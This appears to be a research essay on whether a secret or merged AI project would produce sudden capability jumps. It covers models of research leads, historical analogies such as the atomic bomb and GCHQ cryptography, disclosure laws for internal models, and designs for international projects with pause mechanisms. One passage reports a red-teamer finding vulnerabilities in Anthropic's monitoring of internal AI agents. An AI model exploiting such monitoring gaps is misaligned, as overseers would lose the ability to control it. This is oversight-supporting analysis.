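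In Kokotajlo's model, each project discovers ideas and either shares or hoards them. A project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, which is the public stock plus its own hoard. One can measure its lead over a rival in ideas, or in the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present stock. Kokotajlo mistakenly treated these two measures as the same.

Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas secret. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones faster, and its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

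If only 10% of the leading project's new ideas are its own and the other 90% come from public research, most of its progress comes from work that its competitor can also use. The leader's secret work slowly widens the gap in capability between them, but public research makes both projects progress much faster. The competitor therefore takes less and less time to close a gap of that size.

His assumptions can be turned into numbers. Let *s* be the share of the leader's new ideas that come from its own secret work, and suppose that the total stock of ideas, and with it the pace of discovery, grows by a factor *M*. The rival also does some secret work, at a speed proportional to its own slightly smaller stock. The gap in ideas then grows at only *s* times the rate of the whole stock, so it ends up *M*^*s* times as large. But the rival now gains ideas *M* times as fast, so

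new lead in time ≈ old lead × *M*^*s* / *M*

This works when the lead is much shorter than the time the stock takes to double. If *s* is 0.1 and research speeds up tenfold, the lead in ideas grows by 26% and the lead in time shrinks to about an eighth of its original length.

| Share of new ideas that are the leader's own | Change in its lead in ideas | What becomes of a six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
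| 10% | 1.3 times | about 3 weeks |
| 50% | 3.2 times | about 2 months |
| 90% | 7.9 times | nearly 5 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 6 months |

A project in the first row can't keep outsiders unaware of a new ability for long. Its rivals have the same ability three weeks later, and at least one of them will probably want to sell it.

A merger could force the leading project to find more of its new ideas itself, because some of the public research that now helps every developer comes from the firms it would absorb, and a secretive project would stop publishing that research. If no useful research were left outside the project, its lead would no longer shrink as research sped up. It could then stay silent for as long at the height of takeoff as at the beginning, even though six months at the height might bring an enormous change in ability.

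The last row also assumes that the rival is as good at research as the project. A rival with fewer chips would fall further back once it lost the help of public research. If it progressed half as fast as the project, the gap would grow from six months of the project's work to twelve over the course of a year.

A real project might not get that far. Universities would continue to publish, and Chinese firms might too, though the project could read their work without sharing its own. Secrecy would also hurt the project, because nobody outside could correct its ideas or build on them. And it is unclear how much the firms' secrets matter today. Buck thinks they have little "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models are not very far behind despite being trained with less compute.

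Kokotajlo concluded that leads tend to shrink to the extent that takeoff is spread across many developers. He also guessed that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. A merged American project would do far more than 30%, so his conclusion about shrinking leads seems to offer little reassurance about such a project.

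### What would be hard to hide?

A large AI project probably could not hide its existence. The training run that Berg and Ho imagined would need new power plants, transmission lines and data centers that satellites can photograph. If outside analysts could estimate the project's training compute to within a factor of two, then with compute growing fourfold a year, they would be off by at most six months of growth. That estimate would be a fairly good basis for a forecast.

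Outsiders would know much less about what the project had achieved with the chips. A campus uses about the same amount of power whether it is training one huge model or a hundred small ones, and photographs would not reveal a better training method. Intelligence agencies might learn more. According to AI Frontiers, specialists can study small changes in a facility's power use and its electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. This could help a foreign state, but not outsiders such as hospitals or journalists.

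The number of people a project needs also limits how secret it can be. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers. An AI project would need construction workers too, but few of them would know anything about its models. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers, and Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project's post, expects AGI itself to reduce the number of humans that secret research requires.

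Those few hundred would be hard to recruit in secret. Government background checks can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, so the project might have to turn many of them away. Some would refuse the restrictions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo thought that only the small groups who handle the top models' weights would need such extreme isolation. Researchers who left at the start would know the project's initial methods, and outsiders could use that knowledge to guess where it was heading.

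Spies and leaks would reveal more, but to different audiences. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at large AI labs have told him that China has probably penetrated the labs already. Harris and Harris came to a similar view. A state project would have better protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and Forethought could not tell which effect would be larger. Projects can also reveal models by accident. According to *Claude Mythos*, a developer's blog post by alexcloudstar (2026), a data leak revealed that Claude Mythos existed before Anthropic confirmed it. But knowing that a model exists is only a small part of the warning, and outsiders needed the test results to understand how good Mythos was.

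Leaks may also become less useful as research speeds up. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that spying and gossip might not accelerate along with the technology because they depend on human relationships, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would have some effect. If a secret takes six months to get out and ability doubles every 3.6 months, outsiders learn about a system roughly a third as capable as the current one, or 1/64 as capable if ability doubles every month.

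### Who would still get a warning?

The project's own safety staff need the earliest warning of a large jump, because they have to test each model before colleagues give it more responsibility. But extreme secrecy could prevent some of them from learning about it. The AI Futures Project's post predicts that only security staff, top managers and a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company would know what the newest systems could do, and that a few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy.

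Such a small group is likely to miss things. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, even though Anthropic had plenty of its own experts. A secret project could invite a few people like Rein, but each would increase the risk of a leak.

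The president would probably know. Kokotajlo thinks that even project leaders with bad intentions would tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the work from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already supported it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. He is less confident that Congress would be told. The builders of the atomic bomb hid their work from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. The officials who supervise banks, hospitals and power grids have the most preparing to do, but they might not have the necessary clearance.

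The public would mostly find out last. The project could warn selected groups earlier, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to organizations that could repair vulnerable software. This seems a good way to prepare for cyberattacks, because a limited number of people maintain the most important programs. It would work less well for changes that affect everybody, such as job losses. *Model access for third parties* lists outsiders who might need the newest models, including forecasters, charitable funders, academic laboratories and people who build AI tools for reasoning and cooperation, as well as professional safety testers. The AI Futures Project thinks limited access loses most of the benefits of a full release, which shows more people what AI can do.

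Some foreign governments would learn much more about the project than others. Kokotajlo expects China to find out what is happening whether or not Americans do, just as the Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb. An ally with weaker spies, or one that chose not to spy on the United States, could be as surprised as the American public. Partial knowledge could also be dangerous, because a rival that could see the project's power plants but not its test scores might overestimate how far ahead the project was.

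If this is right, secrecy would make AI progress look more sudden to the American public than to America's main rival. That weakens the security case for hiding what the models can do, though the case for guarding the weights remains strong.

### Could disclosure rules prevent the surprise?

A project can keep its models under strict security and still publish how well they perform. Kokotajlo proposes that once AI reaches agreed scores on certain tests, its developer should maintain a public list of its internal systems' best results. He also proposes that developers publish their arguments that the systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in use internally. Giving that many people access would be hard to combine with strict security, but the list of scores alone would remove most of the jump that outsiders see.

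One drawback of publishing scores is that it shows rivals what is possible. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make everyone race harder, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. Releasing the models would help rivals much more, because they could use the models for their own AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this may be the biggest disadvantage of public release, but it tentatively judges that the benefits are greater.

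Safety rules have tended to focus on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized companies' own policies for this. Testing products before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still the only user.

Newer laws do cover internal use. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send the state a quarterly summary. New York's RAISE Act contains similar rules and takes effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build or test other models.

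Kwon and Casper found large gaps in these rules. The summaries sent to California and New York are confidential and describe risks without including the underlying test data. Neither law defines which changes to a model require a new report between quarters, and neither sets up an independent check. A 2025 federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. The bill's penalties would apply only after a developer had released a system. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see the monitoring data as it comes in.

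Charnock and colleagues would have developers report internal models' scores on tests relevant to AI research after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. At METR's doubling time, reports every 90 days would split a tenfold annual jump into four steps of about 1.8 times each. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues instead call for a new risk report whenever a substantially more capable model goes into internal use. Tying reports to capability would matter more as research sped up, because models would improve more in each fixed interval. Both groups would let developers send sensitive details to regulators privately, so the public would still depend on what the regulators or the developer chose to publish.

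A state project might escape even these rules, since lawmakers wrote them for private companies. SB 53, for example, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they release a model. A project that sold nothing and released nothing would never have to publish one. Congress could require regular public scores in the law that funded the project, but the executive branch would both run the project and decide what to classify.

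## What do the atomic bomb and other secret state programs show?

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a secret state project that produced a sudden technological jump. Physics explains most of the jump's size, and money explains its timing better than secrecy does. Most other large jumps on record happened in the open. In cryptography, secret agencies stayed years ahead of academic researchers without any sudden effect on the world.

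### Who produced the largest jumps?

AI Impacts described five verified discontinuities early in its search and has since continued looking. Grace (2020) reported on 37 technological trends (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events clearly advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The last two columns of this table are a rough classification and not part of the survey.

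| Event | What it broke the record for | Who produced it | Secret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of a structure | Egyptian state | No |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of a ship | Private company | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | Private company | No |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Private company | No |
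| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | German military | Yes |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Two airmen in a modified bomber | No |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Public authority | No |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | US government | Yes |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | Soviet government | Yes |
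| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | University researchers | No |

States and public bodies produced five of the ten events, companies three, and small groups two. Only three were secret, and all three were weapons. Another five events were each worth between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, metal pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

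Two of the three secret jumps have explanations that don't involve secrecy. The Paris Gun fired small shells about 25 miles up to hit a city 75 miles away. It was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly, so earlier armies may have had no use for one. The R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs an extremely high initial speed to cross an ocean. The first one with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane, and anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this. Aeroplanes had passed a similar threshold in 1919, when they could first carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic.

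The survey can't show whether secret state programs are especially likely to produce jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and mostly studied promising ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, therefore treats its results as only a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. One would also need to know how many secret programs produced nothing unusual. If three-tenths of all serious efforts were secret, one would expect three out of ten jumps to come from secret programs even if secrecy made no difference.

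The results weaken the case for treating large jumps as extremely rare. Grace found them more common than she had expected, though a typical trend still had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of jumping ahead by a century's worth of progress. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had several times as many jumps per trend as other measures. The survey included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years or more in either.

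### How large was the bomb's jump?

Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match the energy released by one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure doubled roughly every 500 years, from around 0.5 for gunpowder to around 2 for the best chemical explosives. For Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, it was about 4,500, another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gets about 7,000 years. Extending the old trend as a straight line still gives more than 3,000 years.

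The jump also began a period of much faster progress. The power of the best bombs per kilogram doubled every year and a half, and by 1960 it was about 5 million times that of TNT.

The cost of an explosion shows no such leap. These estimates are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
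| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

AI Impacts finds no clear sign that the first atomic bombs produced explosions more cheaply than chemical explosives did, but the data are weak. The figure for the cost of making one more early bomb comes from an anecdote, and the prices of chemical explosives don't include the other parts of a bomb.

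Christiano's argument predicts small steps in what a developer gets for its money, and applies much less to power per kilogram. Measured by explosive power per dollar, the atomic bomb may not have been much of an exception. However, price per ton understates the bomb's military value. Delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 bombers carrying ten tons each, while a single plane could deliver Fat Man.

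### Was it physics, money or secrecy?

Grace (2015) argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction explains only a tiny part of the atomic bomb's sudden jump in power, though people often cite it as the cause. Uranium does very little until there is enough of it in one place, so nobody could start with a feeble bomb and improve it. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Even if engineers had made steadily stronger bombs from then until 1945, they would have fitted about 7,000 years of progress into less than seven years.

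She argues that the jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and nothing in nature falls in between. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago reactor is instead about how fast a single reactor becomes active once it passes a threshold. He could be right that AI has such a threshold, but the jump from TNT to the bomb is not evidence for it.

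Others think the way the Americans ran the project also mattered. Inventors usually build a nearly useless version of a new device first. The first laser had little practical value, even though the physical advantage of lasers over earlier lights is at least as large as that of nuclear bombs over TNT. Experimenting with lasers was cheap, whereas the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb cost something like a billion dollars. The Americans also wanted a usable weapon quickly and in secret. With more time and material, they might have first tested a device too heavy for any aircraft.

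A critic of this view replied that the Hiroshima bomb was the crude first version. It had hardly any moving parts and wasted most of its fuel, yet it was far more powerful than any chemical bomb. Weapons designers later had to work hard to make nuclear explosions small enough to be comparable to conventional ones.

Physics seems to explain the size of the jump. A first device ten times as heavy as Fat Man and just as powerful would still have been 450 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, or about 3,900 years of progress by the rough method above. A clumsy test device would have mattered more as a warning, because a government could have learned that nuclear explosions were possible before anyone had a bomb to drop.

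Money had more effect on the date. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the war a kind of natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to develop the bomb. The United States spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, a 120-fold increase. The Soviet program had about 20 scientists in 1943. The American surge resembles the exception Christiano accepts, in which spending rises so fast that nobody has made the intermediate investments. There had been little time to make them, because by the time scientists recognized that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort.

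A large budget also let the project avoid relying on a single method. It developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and finished the first of each within three days of each other. It tried several ways of enriching uranium but gave up on centrifuges, which small teams later made about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A merged AI project could also make the mistake of abandoning a method that later proves better.

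The American program also needed help from a separate team. A badly managed committee ran it for three years, and the committee's head filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The British also told the Americans that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons, which the American program had not considered for two years. German scientists apparently never worked this out. A project that had absorbed every other team might be stuck on a mistake like this for years, then advance suddenly when somebody noticed it.

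Secrecy did little to create the jump. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret, but three other physicists thought of it within about a week of Otto Hahn's discovery of fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and on April 29 the *New York Times* ran an article about possible fission explosions. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb was the product of decades of open science, not just three years of secret work.

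The idea of the bomb was public six years before Hiroshima, but the US government hid its progress toward building one. That secrecy made the bomb a far greater surprise to the public, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the program. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, who had expected them to take a decade. Spying probably saved the Soviets some time, though they might have built a bomb within a few years anyway. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Ord's conclusion that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

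### Why did secret cryptography surprise so few people?

Government cryptographers have made several major discoveries years before academics did. The best known is public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. Anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods, which academics later rediscovered and published as RSA and Diffie–Hellman.

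| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 1973, at GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman | 1974, at GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, at IBM | 1990 | 16 years |

When GCHQ revealed its work on public-key encryption in December 1997, people had been able to use it for years, so the announcement changed the recorded history of the subject without giving anyone a new ability.

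GCHQ also did little with its lead. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that the agency never understood what it had found. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to communicate securely with strangers, so the problem that public-key encryption solves for businesses did not seem pressing. GCHQ didn't think of digital signatures either. The first military device to use public-key methods, a secure telephone called the STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s, well after academics had published the methods. A secretive AI project could also be slow to find civilian uses for its models, which would delay their effects on the economy.

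Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It is a way to break a cipher by changing its input slightly and studying how the output changes. IBM's researchers knew about it in 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher. They made DES resist the attack and, after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the story in 1994.

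Outsiders could examine DES all that time. They knew its designers had made some unexplained choices, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. The secret knowledge had affected a product the public used, but outsiders could not interpret the effect until they had made the discovery themselves.

These cases don't show that the agencies were sixteen years ahead in everything. *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Blaze 2008) describes mixed evidence. Skipjack, an NSA cipher, held up well against attacks that academics developed later. But the agency also made blunders, such as flaws in an early version of its SHA algorithm and in the Clipper chip, which it designed to encrypt phone calls. A 1989 internal NSA paper set out arguments for and against sharing cryptography with other countries. Both sides acknowledged that public expertise was growing fast, and the side opposed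 to sharing seemed to believe the agency's mathematical lead was shrinking.

Blaze suspected that the NSA still had a large advantage in areas that interested few civilians, such as decoding unknown radio signals. This fits Kokotajlo's argument that a lead lasts longer when rivals do less of the research. A few clever outsiders with modest computers could catch up in cryptography, but a university could not catch up in frontier AI with such limited resources. A project that controlled most of the chips might therefore keep its discoveries to itself for longer than GCHQ did.

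### Were the United States' rivals racing?

Albert Einstein and Szilard urged President Roosevelt to act in August 1939 because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had a nuclear program, but in June 1942 Hitler's government decided against a full-scale effort. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Most of the Manhattan Project's rapid expansion came after that decision.

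Late in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left the project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

Something similar happened with missiles. The Soviet Union tested the R-7, an intercontinental missile, in August 1957 and used it to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. A month later an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. By 1961, American intelligence had found four, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviets had decided in 1958 not to build a large force.

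Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the ICBM buildup, later concluded that the American atomic bomb and ICBM programs had both raced against an illusory threat. One speculative guess is that this racing brought the atomic bomb perhaps a decade earlier and large ICBM forces about five years earlier. The scientists did have good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet bomb to take a decade.

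A false report of a rival's AI progress could persuade a government to start a crash program. If the program were secret, people who knew the report was wrong might be unable to correct it. The 1961 estimate was itself classified above top secret.

Some writers think the United States is misjudging China's AI effort. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to evidence that the race story misrepresents Chinese priorities. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compare Sputnik with the reaction to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The Senate's Democratic leader said people were calling the model AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison with 1942 is limited because Chinese companies plainly have strong models. It is harder to establish whether the Chinese government is making an all-out effort to reach AGI.

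### How does AI differ from these cases?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: who has command, what safety means, and the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving so much responsibility to one person. But a launch kills people directly, while most of the harm from a released model would come later, when other people misused it.

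This difference matters for visible jumps because a government can show that it has a bomb without letting others use one, while outsiders learn what an AI model can do largely by using it.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is used throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed largely by private companies. She thinks the history is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI. It is more doubtful that the history can help forecast jumps in AI progress, since the features that made the bomb so sudden are largely missing from AI today.

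The atomic bomb had no weaker version that could be sold at a profit, whereas AI developers have sold a long series of models. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project because private wealth and financial markets drive AI development. He cites a colleague's remark that ending the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. Private investment in AI is also already so large that it leaves little room for a wartime surge, since a 120-fold increase in today's capital spending on AI would exceed three times US GDP.

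No one knows of a gap in AI like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. Scaling laws give no sign of an undiscovered method that works far better, though they can't rule one out. Physicists could calculate in 1939 that fission released enormous energy, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how capable a new method will eventually make a system.

A jump in AI could be more disruptive than the bomb because copying a model is much faster than building a weapon. Factories had to produce the uranium or plutonium for every bomb, and by the middle of 1946 the United States had built only nine. A developer that trains a far better model can run thousands of copies within days on chips it already has.

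## Could a single project deliberately slow itself down?

A project without close rivals could stop to test each model before building a stronger one, so centralization might make takeoff smoother. That depends on how long the project's lead lasts and whether its leaders want to use that lead to be cautious. Slowing down can also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when the project speeds up again.

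### How could a project spend its lead?

The leading firms are within a couple of months of each other, so a firm that delays its next model by three months may lose first place. A merger would remove the domestic rivals, so the project would only have to stay ahead of foreign ones.

Suppose the nearest foreign rival is 12 months behind and works at the same speed, and that the next stretch of progress normally takes six months. The rival needs 12 months to reach the project's present level and six more to finish the stretch, so the project can take up to 18 months over that stretch before the rival catches up. In general, a project with a lead of *L* months can take up to *L* + *S* months over a stretch that normally takes *S*. If the rival steals some of the project's research and cuts the lead to four months, the project has only ten months to finish the same stretch.

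| Lead | Longest time for six months' progress | How much slower than normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 7.5 months | 1.25 times |
| 4 months | 10 months | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 18 months | 3 times |
| 3 years | 42 months | 7 times |

Greenblatt (2025) considers similar leads in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, with a leading company two to nine months ahead in one case and the US government securing a lead of one to three years in another. A merged American project might well have a 12-month lead. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, at least in cybersecurity, and merging the American projects could add six months or more.

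The project can use each month of its lead only once. In the example, the rival catches up after 18 months of delay, and any further delay puts it ahead. So it would make sense to save the lead for the most dangerous stage, which may come when AI takes over AI research. If AI researchers could make six months of progress in one month, a project still 12 months ahead could take 13 months to do that work instead of one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives another reason to save the lead until then. Once AI researchers exist, they can also do safety work, so each extra month should bring much more of it.

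Slower progress is not always smoother. The project could leave its best model unchanged for a year and then make six months' progress in a single step. At METR's latest doubling time, the new model's time horizon would be 3.2 times as long as the old one's. If the project instead spread the same progress across six models over 18 months and tested each one, each model's time horizon would be only about 1.2 times as long as the last one's. The lead gives the project time for these small steps, but its managers still have to choose them.

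### Would the lead survive a rival's response?

In a Forethought note on a single Western project (December 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that speeding up American AI development could, paradoxically, reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later. Under this plan, the project would first make a jump by pooling chips and then slow down.

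However, Hadshar and Davidson think China might respond by centralizing its own AI development, and might do so faster or more efficiently than the United States. If this doubled the rival's speed in the example above, the rival would need six months to reach the project's present level and three more to finish the next stretch, so the project would have nine months instead of 18. If bureaucracy had also slowed the project so that the stretch took it eight months, it would have only one month to spare.

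The response could also be weaker than that. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China may not have enough chips to compete. If a shortage halved the rival's speed, the project would have 36 months. A project's ability to slow down therefore depends heavily on the rival's response, which the project can't control and the people planning a merger can't observe in advance.

Theft is harder to predict, because a single project would be better protected but also a more attractive target. Attackers might strike before its defences were ready. If the project grew much larger than the firms it replaced, it could also have more people and buildings to protect.

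Slowing down gives rivals more time to steal the project's best model. If the chance of a theft is 5% each month, it is 26% over six months and 60% over 18 months. A successful theft could wipe out almost the whole lead, including the part the project was saving. A project that plans to go slowly therefore needs better security than one that plans to race, and it needs that security before it slows down.

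The project would also have to guess how far ahead it was. If its intelligence reports estimated the lead at between three and 12 months, cautious managers would plan for three. They would finish the stretch in nine months, even if 18 were available. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a division that would track rivals' progress and plan for emergencies, such as the theft of a model's weights or a rival's development of AGI. Better information would let the project use more of its lead.

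Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is unclear whether a single project would increase or reduce racing with China. They caution readers against being very confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that racing would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. They say they could easily be wrong, for example if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly.

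### Would its leaders want to slow down?

A government that creates a project to beat China may find it politically harder to pause, even if the project is further ahead than any firm would have been. Hadshar and Davidson raise this possibility. Aschenbrenner imagines a scene that shows how it could happen, in which news of a Chinese theft arrives just as somebody suggests a delay. Officials who have spent years warning about a race would have to explain why they were giving up part of their lead.

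The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the United States had evidence that there was no German bomb to fear. The ongoing war with Japan gave the project another purpose, but the precedent still suggests that a project can keep racing after its original reason is gone.

Competition could also continue inside the project. If two teams want the chips for the next large training run, each has a reason to produce impressive results first. A director could order both to slow down, but would depend on them to know how safe their models were. Rival firms have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems, and a merger would remove that source of warnings.

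The design of the project could make a pause easier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving a board the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Under this proposal, a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so the people managing the risks would not be evaluating their own work. The board would be more useful if its members did not answer to the officials who had promised to win the race.

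A single project's main advantage is that its leaders could slow down without first persuading anyone else in the country to do the same. Competing firms can have equally cautious leaders who feel unable to slow down.

### Who would set the pace of an international project?

An international project would have fewer rivals than a national one, but more governments would want a say in how fast it went. Published designs for such a project divide authority over its pace in very different ways.

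**Intelsat for AGI.** MacAskill describes his preferred design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), naming it after the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. He wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI development, so it has "breathing space" to slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

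The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project gave them permission.

The United States would mostly set the pace, because it would have 52% of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. However, the policy on how the project tests models as it makes them more powerful would be settled by a two-thirds vote, and a strict policy could slow the Americans down. According to another note in the series, the United States would "call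 the shots day to day", which Forethought considers more feasible and less bureaucratic.

The other founders could stop the project but not speed it up. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

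MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A country with 5% of the chips could then protest a reckless training run by destroying its share, but the other 95% could continue.

A country that secretly trained a model above the limit would lose its "good standing" once the members found out and voted on it. It would lose its share of the profits and its access to the project's models, and members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. These penalties are serious for a country that expects to depend on the project's AI, but would matter less to one that expected to build its own AGI first.

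China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept that. He acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. If the United States also went ahead without its allies, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold essential equipment, and some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. MacAskill considers many of these threats unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

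The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about two and a half times the compute that xAI used for Grok 3, the largest known training run in mid-2025. Outsiders could legally train models with roughly that much compute, and better methods would make those models stronger every year. MacAskill would let the project change the limit over time, but if it didn't lower the limit as methods improved, its lead would shrink even if no one broke the rules.

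This design also begins with a deliberate acceleration. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If compute would have grown fourfold a year, that is about 10 or 20 months of growth. MacAskill says he would gladly accept an earlier AGI in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. This depends on the project later using its lead as he intends. He has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted.

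In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI", a civilian project named after the European physics laboratory. Companies and countries would first cooperate on secure chips and data centers, then on safety research. They would pool their resources to build much more capable AI only after those steps, and would then distribute weaker versions of it around the world.

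The members would control the pace by agreeing on milestones. They would test their system thoroughly each time its compute or abilities increased by a set amount, and they would ask experts, governments and the public how much risk was acceptable at each stage. If safety research fell behind, they could slow down or stop before the next milestone.

Brundage recognizes that if the pace is put to a vote, a country or company with its own secret AI project could vote for delays to buy time to catch up. He suggests that randomly chosen people might make some of the decisions, because they would have no competing project.

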